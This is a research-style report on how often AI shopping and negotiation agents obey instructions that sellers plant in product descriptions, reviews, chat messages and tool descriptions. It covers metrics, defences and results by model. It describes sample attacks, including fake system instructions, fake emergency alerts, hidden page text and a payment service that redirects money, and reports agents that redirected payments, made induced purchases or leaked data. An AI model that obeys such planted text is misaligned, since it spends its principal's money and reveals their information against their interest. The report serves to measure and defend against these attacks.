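# How often AI shopping and negotiation agents obey instructions planted by sellers

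## How sellers' text reaches a buyer agent, and how obedience is counted

A buyer agent is an AI system that searches, compares, bargains or pays for a person, called its principal. Developers build these agents around a large language model, a program that reads and writes text, and give it tools for opening web pages, messaging shops and placing orders. Some businesses run seller agents, which answer questions and make offers. Google, Shopify, Walmart, Amazon and other companies have developed the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), an open standard that lets an agent search a shop's catalogue, fill a cart, check out and track the order.

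A shopping agent has to read what sellers write, and sellers can put instructions to the agent in a product description. Security researchers call this prompt injection. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an adversary introducing instructions into the content a model processes, so that the model departs from its intended behaviour. In a shop, the injected text is a planted instruction, which is text from a seller or another outsider, such as a reviewer, that directs the buyer agent as if its author had authority over the agent.

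Published figures for how often agents obey sellers' planted instructions range from almost never to every time. The figures vary partly because some agents obey more readily than others, and partly because studies placed the text in different places and counted different behaviors as obedience.

### One purchase, step by step

A buyer asks an agent for a waterproof jacket and says they will pay at most $150. That limit is the buyer's reservation price, and any seller would like to know it. So far, the agent has read only the buyer's words.

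The agent then searches, and the results are mostly product names, titles and descriptions written by sellers. OpenAI asks merchants who submit goods through its *Product feed schema* to keep titles to 150 characters and descriptions to 5,000, or roughly 800 words per item. The schema leaves out individual reviews and customers' questions and includes only a review count and an average rating. This prevents strangers from adding text to a listing, but sellers can still write what they want in the description.

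An agent that opens the listing in a browser reads much more. *Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces StakeBench, a test that runs inside a working imitation of an online shop. The attacker can write only what an ordinary participant could: reviews, their ratings, and the seller's own product data. Reviews let an outsider put text on someone else's product page. In the shopping test in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025), a review of the product the agent should buy ends with an instruction meant to stop the purchase.

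Some text on a page is invisible to human shoppers. *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026) lists comments in the page's code, white text on a white background, alternative text for images, elements positioned off the screen, and zero-width characters. Whether the model receives this text depends on how the agent reads pages, since an agent that reads the code can pick up a comment that never appears in a screenshot. Images can also contain text, and in a small side experiment Wang and colleagues added false promotional claims to the image of a 15-can pack of Diet Pepsi, changing nothing else. The share of runs in which agents chose that pack rose from 10% to 77%. When the page also showed a low rating for the pack, the share was 23%.

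If the shop has a seller agent, the buyer agent next reads that agent's messages. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates a two-sided market in which agents act for both customers and businesses. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), treats the seller agent's messages as the main channel in the simplest AP2 set-up, because the buyer agent uses them to assemble the cart and negotiate the terms. The buyer agent may also have read the seller's "agent card" beforehand, which lists the seller agent's identity, network address and abilities. In chat, unlike in a listing, the seller can react to what the buyer agent has just written.

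The offer then arrives as a checkout with items, prices and totals, to which the shop can attach free-text messages. Under UCP, when the checkout is incomplete, the buyer's software should inspect those messages and try to resolve whatever they raise. One harmless example in UCP's documentation is a warning that the shop sells its steel fasteners by the kilogram and has converted the requested 2.75 pounds to 1.25 kilograms. Acting on sellers' messages is therefore part of the agent's job at this step, and a rule of ignoring everything sellers write would break the checkout.

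Payment has the strongest protection. Under AP2, the user authorises a purchase by signing a "mandate" that carries a digital fingerprint of the exact cart, so a payment approved for one cart fails on another. The agent can also sign, within limits that the user signed earlier. The signature protects the transaction from then on, but Aviv and colleagues stress that it does not cover the listings, tool results and chat messages that influenced what the agent put in the cart. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can yet prevent prompt injection and treats every language model and agent as a potential attacker.

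Throughout these steps, planted text can also reach agents through the descriptions that providers write for their tools and services, which agents read when choosing among them. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) describes an agent that looks up a payment service in a marketplace while booking a business trip. The service's description contains a supposed compliance rule about where to send the money. Several widely used commercial models followed the rule and sent the payment to the attacker. Others refused, including Claude 3 Haiku, a small, now old Anthropic model.

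A model receives the buyer's request, the page, the chat and the tool descriptions as one sequence of tokens (the word fragments that models work on). According to Wang and colleagues, an agent has no reliable mechanism for treating one part as instruction and the rest as data. A sentence in a listing can therefore influence the agent's next action, as the buyer's request does, unless developers have designed the surrounding software to prevent it.

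### Orders, persuasion and false claims

Sellers can also influence an agent without giving it orders, and studies often report the results together with those for planted instructions. A kettle listing that tells AI shoppers to pick this kettle and look no further contains a planted instruction. A listing that describes the kettle as a best-seller loved by thousands of customers uses persuasion, which gives the agent reasons, true or false, to choose an offer without ordering it to do so. A listing that says the rival kettle went out of production last year, when it is still on sale, makes a plain false claim. False claims can also persuade, but plain ones differ in that even a perfectly careful reasoner who believed them would choose wrongly.

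An agent that follows the note has obeyed the wrong party, whereas one that leans towards a product labelled a best-seller may only be doing what a sensible human shopper does with little evidence. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured how much such labels sway an agent's choice in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, and they caution that this influence does not prove an irrational bias.

Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Standing, Not Truth*, tested a false claim without an accompanying instruction. Agents chose between two software packages, one of whose descriptions falsely said the other was no longer being developed. The claim succeeded in 72 of 72 pairs on the undefended agent in the main experiment. Across thirteen other agents, it succeeded in 50.7% of decisions, with rates for individual models ranging from zero to almost 100%. They also read twelve published defences in full and found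 none that could distinguish such a claim from ordinary marketing. Several of those defences look for instructions, which the claim did not contain. A high success rate for false claims is therefore bad for shoppers, but it is not evidence that agents obey sellers' instructions.

Some papers use the term "injection" for text that is partly or wholly persuasion rather than instruction. *AgentLAB* (2026) applies it to claims that premium goods last longer and that athletes prefer them. In its published example, the agent bought an item at $49.99 when the cheapest on view cost $13.71, although the quoted lines contained no instruction to do so. The strongest "prompt injection" in *Magentic Marketplace* combines an order to avoid rival restaurants with invented health and fraud scares about them, so a result could come from either part.

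### Three orders that cost the principal money

A seller could instruct an agent to do almost anything, but three instructions directly affect the price and quality of what the buyer gets.

A planted instruction to reveal the budget takes effect during the conversation, before any offer is made. A seller who learns that the jacket buyer would pay up to $150 has little reason to offer the jacket at $110.

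Sellers can plant an instruction to skip comparisons in a search description, a listing or a chat message. They may instruct the agent to rank one product first, contact no other sellers, or accept the current offer. The harm is hard to see afterwards, because the user may receive a decent jacket and never learn that a better one was two results further down.

An order to pay pushes the agent to complete a purchase the user did not ask for, or to send the money somewhere else, as in the business-trip case. StakeBench's attack goals include induced purchases and the disclosure of personal and payment data. Wang and colleagues found that induced purchases often succeeded with little disruption to the user's own task, so checking that the task was completed would not reveal them.

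Even without a planted instruction, some agents mention their budget, some accept the first offer, and nearly every successful task ends with a payment to somebody. Measuring obedience therefore requires counting how often agents do these things both with and without the instruction.

### Counting obedience

The obedience rate, $p_1$, is the share of runs in which the agent does what the planted instruction says, measured over many runs of the same test. The control condition is the same test without the instruction, and $p_0$ is the share of those runs in which the agent does the same thing anyway. The difference, $p_1 - p_0$, is the excess obedience, the part attributable to the instruction.

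Excess obedience has an awkward property. If agents already do the thing in 80% of control runs, the excess can never be more than 20 points, however powerful the order. A normalised form corrects for this. Suppose a share $p_0$ of runs would go the seller's way regardless, and the order converts a fraction $e$ of the remaining $1 - p_0$. Then

$$p_1 = p_0 + e(1 - p_0), \qquad \text{so} \qquad e = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{1 - p_0}.$$

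Suppose three identical sellers compete for 300 purchases. In the control condition, one of them makes 100 sales, so $p_0$ is 33%. It then plants an instruction in its listing and makes 160 sales over another 300 purchases. The raw obedience rate is 160/300, or 53%, but this includes sales the seller would have made anyway. The excess over the control rate is 20 percentage points. The normalised effect is 30%, because the seller gained 60 of the 200 purchases that would have gone elsewhere. With samples of this size, the excess has a margin of error of about 8 points either way.

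The control figure has to come from actual runs, even when three identical sellers would be expected to get a third of the sales each, because agents often favour whichever option they see first. If the seller at the top of the list makes 150 sales without a planted instruction, 160 sales with one would mean very little. Buecheler and colleagues therefore swap the products' positions so that each appears first equally often. For some comparisons, they also add a neutral sentence of matching length to the rival product's description, which rules out a preference for longer descriptions as the explanation.

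In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026) built an AP2 shopping agent on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. They planted an instruction in one product's description to rank that product first. The product came first in none of the 10 control runs and in all 10 attacked runs. Because the control rate $p_0$ is zero, the raw rate, the excess and the normalised effect are all 100%. With only ten attacked runs, though, a true obedience rate of around 70% could still produce ten out of ten. In four of those runs the product also partly fitted the request, which makes it less clear that the instruction caused the ranking.

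Many studies report only $p_1$. Wang and colleagues repeated some StakeBench cases on clean pages, but they used those runs to check for failed tasks and erratic behaviour, and they report attack success as a raw rate. When the attacker's product belonged to the category the user wanted, the attack induced a purchase in 71% of runs with the browser agent BrowserUse and 79% with another, NanoBrowser. For a product from a different category, the figures fell to 31% and 28%. Agents may find an instruction to buy a relevant product more believable. They might also have bought that product fairly often without the instruction, but we can't tell how much of the gap this explains without $p_0$.

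The WebShop experiment in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* uses a different method to get close to the normalised form. Its attack tries to stop a purchase, so the experiment first finds which target products the agent selects in 3 of 5 trials without an attack. Excluding products the agent would have missed anyway has roughly the same effect as dividing by $1 - p_0$.

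Subtraction cannot reveal differences between cues that all score near the maximum. In tests by Buecheler and colleagues, six persuasive cues each won at least 95% of choices between otherwise matched products, so they looked equally strong. The researchers then raised the price of the favoured product until agents chose it only half the time. The weakest cue offset a price premium of 1.6%, and the strongest offset 21.4%. Planted instructions could differ in the same way. Two that each succeed 97% of the time with identical kettles might have different success rates once the promoted kettle costs $10 more.

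Rates also depend on whether the agent reaches the planted text. In one StakeBench comparison, BrowserUse made the induced purchase in 70.8% of runs when it started from the shop's home page and in 97.2% when it started directly at the planted instruction. The difference seems, from the logs, to come from runs that went wrong before the agent read the instruction. An agent that shops badly can therefore look resistant, and its rate may rise as its shopping improves.

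Finally, studies differ in how far they follow the agent through a purchase. Louck and colleagues distinguish four stages: the agent names a choice, it calls a tool to act on that choice, the system allows the call, and the call has an effect in the world. Debi and colleagues counted a first place in a ranking as obedience, whereas StakeBench requires an executed action. An agent that ranks the wrong jacket first has obeyed an instruction to skip comparisons, but the person it is shopping for may still notice before paying.

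## Three views of the danger

Researchers can agree on an obedience rate and still disagree about how much a shopper should worry. Most of their arguments fit one of three views. On the exploit view, planted instructions are already a working attack on buyer agents, and sellers have good reason to use it. On the capability view, obedience is mainly a fault of small or old models and becomes less common as models improve. On the containment view, any model can sometimes be fooled, so developers should limit what a fooled agent can do. The researchers don't use these labels, and several hold parts of more than one view.

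### The exploit view

Debi and colleagues assume a malicious merchant who can write product descriptions but has no access to signatures, credentials or payment systems. Any ordinary seller has the same access. AP2's signatures "do not protect decision-making", so a seller who can get a jacket to the top of the agent's ranking doesn't need to forge anything.

The text is also easy to write. Wang and colleagues say that such attacks work "without sophisticated attack engineering", and give the example of a plainly worded instruction in a product review. They tested two browser agents with two models. Planted instructions succeeded in 42% to 69% of runs, depending on the pairing, and they found no attack goal that the agents reliably resisted. They also point out that even when the shopper gets an acceptable product, a rival seller loses the sale and the shop's rankings become less trustworthy.

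A human swindler has to work on each customer separately, whereas one listing reaches every agent that opens it. Agents built on the same model are likely to react to it in similar ways, so a wording that works once will probably work again. If $N$ agents read the listing, and each extra success is worth $g$ to the seller, the seller's expected gain is roughly

$$N\,(p_1 - p_0)\,g - c,$$

where $p_1 - p_0$ is the excess obedience and $c$ is the cost of the attempt. Suppose 50,000 agents open a listing in a month and each extra sale brings in $20. An excess of only 0.2 percentage points then produces 100 extra sales, or $2,000, from a sentence that took a minute to write. Most of $c$ is the risk of getting caught, which could be large for a business that depends on a single marketplace. The red-team studies measure $p_1$ and sometimes $p_0$, but not that risk.

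Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) make the strongest recent case for the exploit view in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*. They argue that a well-trained model can refuse an injected order, but a false claim about stock contains no order to refuse; it "states a premise the agent reasons over". They add that resistance "tracks neither vendor, price tier, nor model capability". One non-Google model gave way only 1.2% of the time, so they think that developers can train for resistance, but that a business choosing a model cannot specify or verify it.

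Louck and colleagues report that their false claims worked on model tiers where planted orders failed. The results for orders alone are close to what the capability view predicts.

### The capability view

Bansal and colleagues tested agents in their simulated market in 2025 and wrote that "Frontier models demonstrate robust manipulation resistance", meaning the most capable models of the time. They saw a clear divide by size and capability. Planted orders often redirected every payment made by GPT-4o and two small open models, but hardly affected Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* (Huang, Payne and colleagues, 2026), written by several of the same researchers, described Sonnet 4.5 as "nearly immune" to those attacks.

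The most direct statements about newer models come from a developer, Anthropic. In July 2026, Anthropic's Boris Cherny called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" (quoted in Willison, 2026). In the model's system card, which describes its safety tests, Anthropic reports that resistance to prompt injection improved more than any other agent-safety result since the previous version, Opus 4.8. Anthropic later described another model, Mythos 5.1, as its most robust yet on an outside benchmark.

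Anthropic has an obvious interest in saying so, but people who don't sell models have noticed the same trend. In June, Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, described a public challenge to make an email assistant running on Opus 4.6 leak a secret. About 6,000 attempts failed, and Willison concluded that the labs' training does seem to make these attacks "much harder to pull off".

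A capable model might ignore an order in a product description because it reasons well enough to see that a seller has no authority over it, or because its developer trained it on many examples of such orders. The benchmark figures in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) give some support to both explanations. Within OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time against Sol, the most capable variant, and 30.4% and 43.9% of the time against the other two. But they succeeded almost as often against Sol as against its predecessor, GPT-5.5 (20.8%), and ten times as often as against Opus 5 (2.0%). General ability is unlikely to explain a tenfold gap between two leading models from the same summer. Specific training probably explains much of it, in which case a shopper can't assume that a newer or cleverer model will be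 safer.

### The containment view

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect models and attack detectors to improve, but think the improvements will stay "inherently brittle". They compare the problem to image recognition, where more than a decade of research has produced no general way to stop slightly altered pictures from fooling models. They argue that once an agent has read untrusted text, its design should make it "impossible for that input to trigger any consequential actions". They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on the current kind of language model can meet this standard, so they recommend narrower agents, such as a booking assistant that fixes its plan before it reads any hotel's description.

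They are also wary of relying on the user to catch mistakes by approving each sensitive action. Tired or overloaded people approve things they shouldn't, and constant requests defeat the purpose of having an agent.

The designers of AP2 argue similarly. In a passage that Louck and colleagues quote, they say that checking each purchase against limits the user has signed keeps the worst damage "strictly bounded", even when a planted instruction has led the agent to a malicious product. The limits can include a price range and a list of permitted payees. Louck and colleagues reply that the limits help only if a developer fills them in, and that one of AP2's own sample agents leaves them empty.

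Willison was impressed by the email challenge but reaches the same conclusion. Willison says the 6,000 failed attempts provide "no guarantees that someone with a more sophisticated approach couldn't get through", and advises against deploying any system in which an injection could cause irreversible damage. In shopping, only some of the damage is reversible, since a buyer can usually return the wrong jacket but can't take back a budget that the seller has already seen.

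Shopping also makes containment harder, because sellers' descriptions have to affect what the agent buys. A $150 limit will stop the agent from buying a $400 jacket, but not from buying a worse jacket at $149. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept a similar weakness in their design for a product recommender, which processes each review separately. This kind of containment leaves a planted instruction with roughly the influence of an advertisement. A malicious review can still make its own product look good, as an ordinary glowing review could, but it can't affect how the system reads reviews of rival products.

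### Where the views are compatible

Schneier holds two of the views. He writes that preventing prompt injection is "impossible in the general case" and that "we are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases". Anthropic also holds both. It reported an attack success rate of about 1% for its browser agent running on Opus 4.5, but still wrote, "No browser agent is immune to prompt injection".

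The formula for the seller's gain shows why these views don't contradict each other. Better models reduce $p_1 - p_0$, and limits on the agent reduce $g$, the value of each success. The exploit view concerns whether what remains, multiplied by a large $N$, still exceeds the seller's cost. In the earlier example, an excess of 20 points would have brought the seller $200,000 a month. Cutting it to 0.2 points would remove 99% of that gain, but the remaining $2,000 a month may still exceed the cost.

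The three views differ on what to do next. Someone persuaded by the capability view might switch to a well-trained model and let the agent pay without asking. On the containment view, that agent should have a spending limit however good the model is. If the exploit view is right, marketplaces should already be searching their listings for planted text.

### The questions on which they part

Testing older and newer models on the same planted text in the same shop would help decide between these views. If obedience fell steadily across all developers' models, that would favour the capability view. If it fell only for developers who train their models to resist injection, that would support a narrower version of the same view. If new models obeyed about as often as old ones, that would support the exploit view. Comparing models across different studies can't settle this. Bansal and colleagues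 counted Gemini 2.5 Flash among the models that mostly resisted manipulation, but the same model ranked the planted product first in all ten of Debi and colleagues' attacked runs.

Low rates may also reflect clumsy attacks. Huang and colleagues automatically generated thousands of strange bargaining tactics, some of which pushed GPT-5.1 into deals at a loss, but the tactics were mostly persuasion rather than planted instructions. If planted instructions still failed after attackers had revised them many times, that would be strong evidence for the capability view. If attackers could always find a wording that worked with enough effort, the containment view would be right about models, but the exploit view would be right only if that effort were within an ordinary seller's means.

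Agents also make costly mistakes without planted instructions. In the simulated market, every model strongly favoured the first offer it received. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) bases its figure on nine models and 6,156 shopping trips. If agents skip comparisons or reveal budgets nearly as often without planted instructions as with them, the instructions add little, and a seller might gain more by answering first. That would count against the exploit view but not against spending limits, which work whatever caused the mistake. If these mistakes are rare without planted instructions and common with them, that would favour the exploit view.

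The software around a model, called the scaffold, makes it harder to credit a result to the model itself. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 browser scenarios with two protective layers switched on, and at a rate of 3.7% without them. If one model's rate varies widely with its scaffold, developers should put more effort into the scaffold, as the containment view recommends. If the same models come out best in every scaffold, that supports the capability view. One of the two layers scans incoming text for hidden instructions, which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues would class as another fallible detector. The other blocks dangerous actions, which is closer to containment.

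Realistic tests could raise or lower the estimates. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026) reports that a widely used method for testing product rankings shows the model all the candidate products at once. In a real shop, the search engine might never return the listing that contains the planted text. The exploit view would be weaker if success rates fell sharply once agents had to find products for themselves, and stronger if the rates held up in working shops with the agents people now use.

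Finally, it is unclear whether sellers are trying to plant instructions. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to steer agents into cryptocurrency payments. So some people think the attack is worth attempting, though tricking an agent into a payment is different from an established shop trying to outsell its rivals. The best evidence for the exploit view would be planted instructions in many ordinary marketplace listings, with signs that they led to sales. A wide search that found almost none would weaken that view, but would not show whether sellers had tried and failed or had yet to try.

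## Whether more capable models ignore sellers' orders

Much of the support for the view that more capable models ignore sellers' orders comes from a manipulation experiment in *Magentic Marketplace*, which Bansal and colleagues published in October 2025. The experiment showed seven models the same planted text in the same simulated market, so differences between the models can't come from different shops or wording. Those models are now at least a year old. The most detailed figures for newer models come from Anthropic, but they cover agents that use browsers and other software in general and don't report shopping separately.

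### The simulated market

Bansal and colleagues invented all the customers and businesses. The businesses are either Mexican restaurants or home-improvement contractors. Each customer asks for one to three items and one or two amenities. For example, one customer wants crispy flautas, at about $11, from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The small market has 33 customers and the larger one has 100, with three businesses for every customer. Prices vary between businesses, and only some businesses have the amenities a given customer wants.

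Agents can take five actions: searching, sending a text message, sending an order proposal, paying, and fetching new messages. Only buyer agents search and pay, and only seller agents send proposals, which list the items and their prices. A buyer agent typically searches, reads a list of business names and descriptions, asks a few businesses about amenities and prices, and pays for one of the proposals it receives.

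The buyer agent's task is to find a business that meets every requirement at the lowest price. The customer's benefit from a purchase is

$$U = V F - P,$$

where $P$ is the price paid, $F$ is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any, and $V$ is what a satisfactory order is worth to the customer. Bansal and colleagues set $V$ at twice the average price of the items. If flautas cost $11 on average, $V$ is $22. A $10 plate at a suitable restaurant then leaves the customer $12 better off, and a $10 plate at a restaurant without live music leaves them $10 worse off. The manipulation experiment, however, reports which businesses got paid and not this score, so it can't tell us how much a redirected payment cost the customer.

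The manipulated text was in the business descriptions, which buyer agents receive with their search results. An agent could therefore read it at the first step, without opening a page or starting a chat. This mostly avoids a problem in StakeBench, where some agents made mistakes before they reached the planted instruction.

### Two orders and three kinds of persuasion

Bansal and colleagues list six strategies, including a control in which the business describes itself honestly. Three of the other five are forms of persuasion, in which the business claims awards and certificates it doesn't have, invents reviews and 50,000 satisfied customers, or warns of food poisoning at nearby restaurants.

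The remaining two are planted instructions. The basic version falsely marks the end of the description, then adds a fake system instruction requiring agents to choose this restaurant whatever else they find. The strong version imitates an emergency alert and tells agents not to contact the rival restaurants, citing the invented health and fraud scares.

The food-poisoning warning and the strong order both use fear to steer the agent away from rivals, but only the order claims authority over the agent. If a model ignores the warning but obeys the order, it is probably responding to the claim of authority. If both work, the appeal to fear may be enough to change the model's behavior.

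### Results by model

Bansal and colleagues ran each model five times under every condition in each trade. They then averaged the number of payments, out of a possible three, that the manipulated business received.

| Model | Response to planted instructions | Response to persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost none | Almost none |
| GPT-4.1 | Typically under 1.0 of 3.0 payments | Typically under 1.0 |
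| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Typically under 1.0, but the strong order had some effect in the restaurant market | Typically under 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | Often every payment | Some increase |
| GPT-OSS-20b | Often every payment | Increase, especially from fake awards and popularity |
| Qwen3-4b | Often every payment | Increase, especially from fake awards and popularity |
| Qwen3-14b | Too few payments to judge | Too few payments to judge |

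If the manipulated restaurant had two equally suitable rivals, agents choosing at random would give it 1.0 payments on average, so a result under 1.0 doesn't mean that a third of the agents obeyed. The better evidence of resistance is that these models' payments stayed "relatively stable" across most conditions, including the control. But Bansal and colleagues show the control results as bars in a chart and give no figures in the text, so readers can't calculate precisely how much the manipulation raised each model's payments to the restaurant.

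The result for Gemini 2.5 Flash is ambiguous because it is unclear which restaurants' payments the figure describes. According to the paper, the strong order had some effect in the restaurant market, "with mean payment dropping to 1.6". The surrounding sentences are about payments to manipulated businesses, which would mean the manipulator got 1.6 of 3.0 payments (53%). But a successful attack should raise the manipulator's payments. In a summary on Microsoft's website, Bansal and colleagues write that the strong order affected payments to the *unmanipulated* businesses, which fits the word "dropping" better. On that reading, the honest restaurants got 1.6 payments and the manipulator got at most 1.4 (47%). The manipulator's share could be lower still, because an agent that believed every other restaurant was closed or under investigation might have bought nothing.

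So the strong order probably won somewhat less than half of Gemini's payments. Even that share is far worse than Sonnet 4.5's result, and too high for a model that people might trust to shop unsupervised.

A caption in the summary describes GPT-4.1 as significantly more vulnerable than Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the paper puts both among the resistant models. The caption probably names the wrong model, since the description of the chart lists GPT-4o, not GPT-4.1. The summary also attributes to Sonnet 4 the resistance that the paper reports for Sonnet 4.5. These look like slips, but the GPT-4.1 test would be worth repeating before anyone relied on the result.

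### An agent that rarely manages to pay

Qwen3-14b sent few payments to manipulated businesses, but it also sent few to other businesses. Bansal and colleagues read seven of its runs and found that it sometimes stopped before paying, criticised its own wrong actions while carrying them out, or bought from one business after another with no criteria for choosing. In a separate test of which offer each model accepts, its acceptance rate was 0% for the first, second and third offers.

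Let $q$ be the share of runs that end in a payment to somebody, and $r$ the share of those payments that go to the seller who planted the instruction. If each run has at most one payment, the obedience rate is

$$p_1 = q\,r.$$

Suppose one model completes only 2 of 15 purchases and pays the manipulator both times, while another completes all 15 and pays the manipulator twice. Both have an obedience rate of 2/15, or 13%, even though the first obeyed in every purchase it completed and the second usually didn't. If the first model got better at completing purchases and still obeyed each time, its obedience rate would rise sharply.

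Something like this may explain the gap between the two Qwen models. Qwen3-4b is smaller than Qwen3-14b but more recent, and it could complete purchases. When it read the planted instructions, it sent all its payments to the manipulator. Qwen3-14b might not have done the same, but there is no reason to call it resistant.

Looking only at completed purchases can also mislead, because a careful agent might notice the planted text, distrust the whole market and stop. That would be a reasonable response to an attack, but it would look the same as a crash in the payment figures. Testers can tell the two apart by reading the logs and by checking whether the agent completes its purchases in the control condition. Sonnet 4.5's payments stayed near three in every condition, according to the description of the chart, so it was shopping normally while ignoring the manipulators.

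### Shopping skill is not the same as resistance

The best shoppers in the market were not always the hardest to fool. GPT-4o was a competent shopper. Without manipulation, it did better than choosing at random, or choosing the cheapest, among restaurants with the right menu. It also coped unusually well with long lists. When Bansal and colleagues raised the number of search results from 3 to 100, the total benefit to GPT-4o's customers fell only from about 1,550 to 1,450. For Claude Sonnet 4 it fell from 1,800 to 600, partly because the model kept contacting businesses that didn't sell what the customer wanted.

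Some results don't fit the simple view that more capable models are better at ignoring sellers' orders. GPT-4o sent all its payments to the manipulator under the planted instructions, while a Claude model from the same family as Sonnet 4 ignored them. GPT-OSS-20b served restaurant customers better than GPT-4o did, but was just as easy to redirect.

A newer release date didn't guarantee resistance either. OpenAI released GPT-OSS-20b several months after GPT-4.1, but only GPT-4.1 resisted. The resistant models were all commercial products from large developers, which had the means to train them against planted instructions. They were also probably much larger than the two small open models that failed. The experiment can't separate the effects of size and training because it tested only seven models, one of which could barely shop. It does show that some models available in 2025 could read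 a crude order in a listing and ignore it, which is an important part of the view that more capable models resist such orders.

The sample is also small, with only 15 possible payments per condition in each trade (three in each of five runs). That is enough to show that GPT-4o was vulnerable to sellers' instructions, but not to distinguish a model that obeys them 1% of the time from one that never does.

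### Developers' figures for newer models

Anthropic's published figures show how much the result depends on the test. VentureBeat reported several of these figures for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and The Decoder reported those for Opus 5 in July. An "attempt" is one try at attacking the model, and a rate after several attempts counts the attacker as successful if at least one worked.

| Model and test | Attempts | Attack success |
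|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, coding, no safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | up to 200 | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, with safeguards | up to 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 5.5% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 2.0% |

The benchmark from Gray Swan, a security company, covers prompt injection in general. Its graphical-interface test is closer to shopping than its coding test, because the agent works through screens and buttons as a person would. The same model could look perfectly safe or very unsafe, depending on which row a reader sees.

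In the browser test, no attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 scenarios with its safeguards on, and the attack success rate was 3.7% with them off. No whole number of scenarios out of 129 comes to 3.7%, so that figure probably counts individual attempts, and the two rates may have different denominators.

The Gray Swan figures don't directly show how often a single visit to a malicious listing goes wrong, but they do set limits. If an attack succeeds at least once in 15 attempts 2.0% of the time, the average success rate per attempt must be between about 0.13% (2.0% divided by 15) and 2.0%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, whose rate after 15 attempts was 20.0%, the range is about 1.3% to 20%. The lower end applies if successes are spread thinly across the scenarios, and the upper end if the attack works every time in a few scenarios.

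Opus 4.6's results suggest that failures cluster, with some situations easy for the attacker and others very hard. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would almost certainly get through within 15 attempts, but more than a fifth of the attacks had still not succeeded after 200. An average is therefore of little use for predicting the risk at any particular shop.

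Comparisons across tests are even less reliable. Anthropic's earlier figure of about 1%, for its browser agent on Opus 4.5, came from an attacker that Anthropic built to try and combine many techniques already known to work. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes the 1% as still a meaningful risk. The gap between 1% for Opus 4.5 and 17.8% for Opus 4.6 is more likely due to differences in the tests and safeguards than to the newer model being far worse.

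Small gaps within one test may not mean much either. On the Gray Swan benchmark, Mythos 5 scored 2.6% and Fable 5 scored 2.8%. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the two names stand for one underlying model, with looser safeguards on Mythos, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic treats Mythos 5's safety results as applying to Fable 5. If near-identical systems can differ by 0.2 points, Opus 5's 0.6-point lead over Mythos 5 is weak evidence of a real difference. Opus 5's improvement on Opus 4.8, from 5.5% to 2.0%, is more convincing.

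The models' ranking can also change from one test to another. Mythos 5 had the best Gray Swan result of any model when it came out in June 2026, but on coding and computer-use safety tests it scored between Opus 4.8 and an earlier Mythos preview. Resistance to planted instructions may be several skills that a developer has to train separately.

These figures don't cover the newest models. The Claude scores come from models older than Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, whose November system card from Anthropic has its own section on prompt injection in agents. The OpenAI score comes from a model that predates GPT-6.2 Astra, and there is no score for Google's Gemini 4. Given the trend up to Opus 5, a person choosing a shopping agent in December 2026 can reasonably expect a current Claude model to resist crude orders well, but can't assume the same of every leading model.

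Planted instructions may also be harder for models to recognize in shopping than in these tests. A request to email someone's passwords is suspicious because it has nothing to do with buying a kettle, but an instruction to choose a particular kettle looks much more like part of the job. StakeBench supports this explanation, with higher success rates for products in the category the user wanted. A 2% rate from a general benchmark may therefore not carry over to shopping.

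### A fake deal that Claude Opus never bought

The fake-deal test of November 2026 was much larger. Manic (2026), who writes about websites and AI agents as No Hacks, sent nine models Christmas shopping 6,156 times for *AI Shoppers Bought An Obviously Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*. Claude Opus was the only model that never bought the fake deal.

The overall rate of 37% means about 2,280 bad purchases, all made by eight of the nine models. If each of the nine had the same number of runs, 684, those eight bought the fake deal about 42% of the time on average. Many agents were therefore still easy to cheat in late 2026.

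Manic's test is good evidence about how easily agents are fooled, but only indirect evidence about whether they obey sellers' orders, because a fake deal is a false claim rather than an order. An agent could be good at spotting absurd discounts and still obey a note telling it to skip the other shops.

The problem with Qwen3-14b could also apply to Claude Opus. An agent that abandoned most of its shopping trips would rarely buy a fake deal, or anything else, so Claude Opus's clean record shows resistance only if it also made a normal number of genuine purchases.

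Suppose it does. A perfect record still leaves room for a small failure rate. If the true rate is $p$ and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that would still produce a perfect record at least 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

With 684 runs, this upper limit is 3/684, or about 0.44%. Claude Opus's true rate may well be lower, but 684 runs are too few to show it. The same rule gives an upper limit for other tests with no failures.

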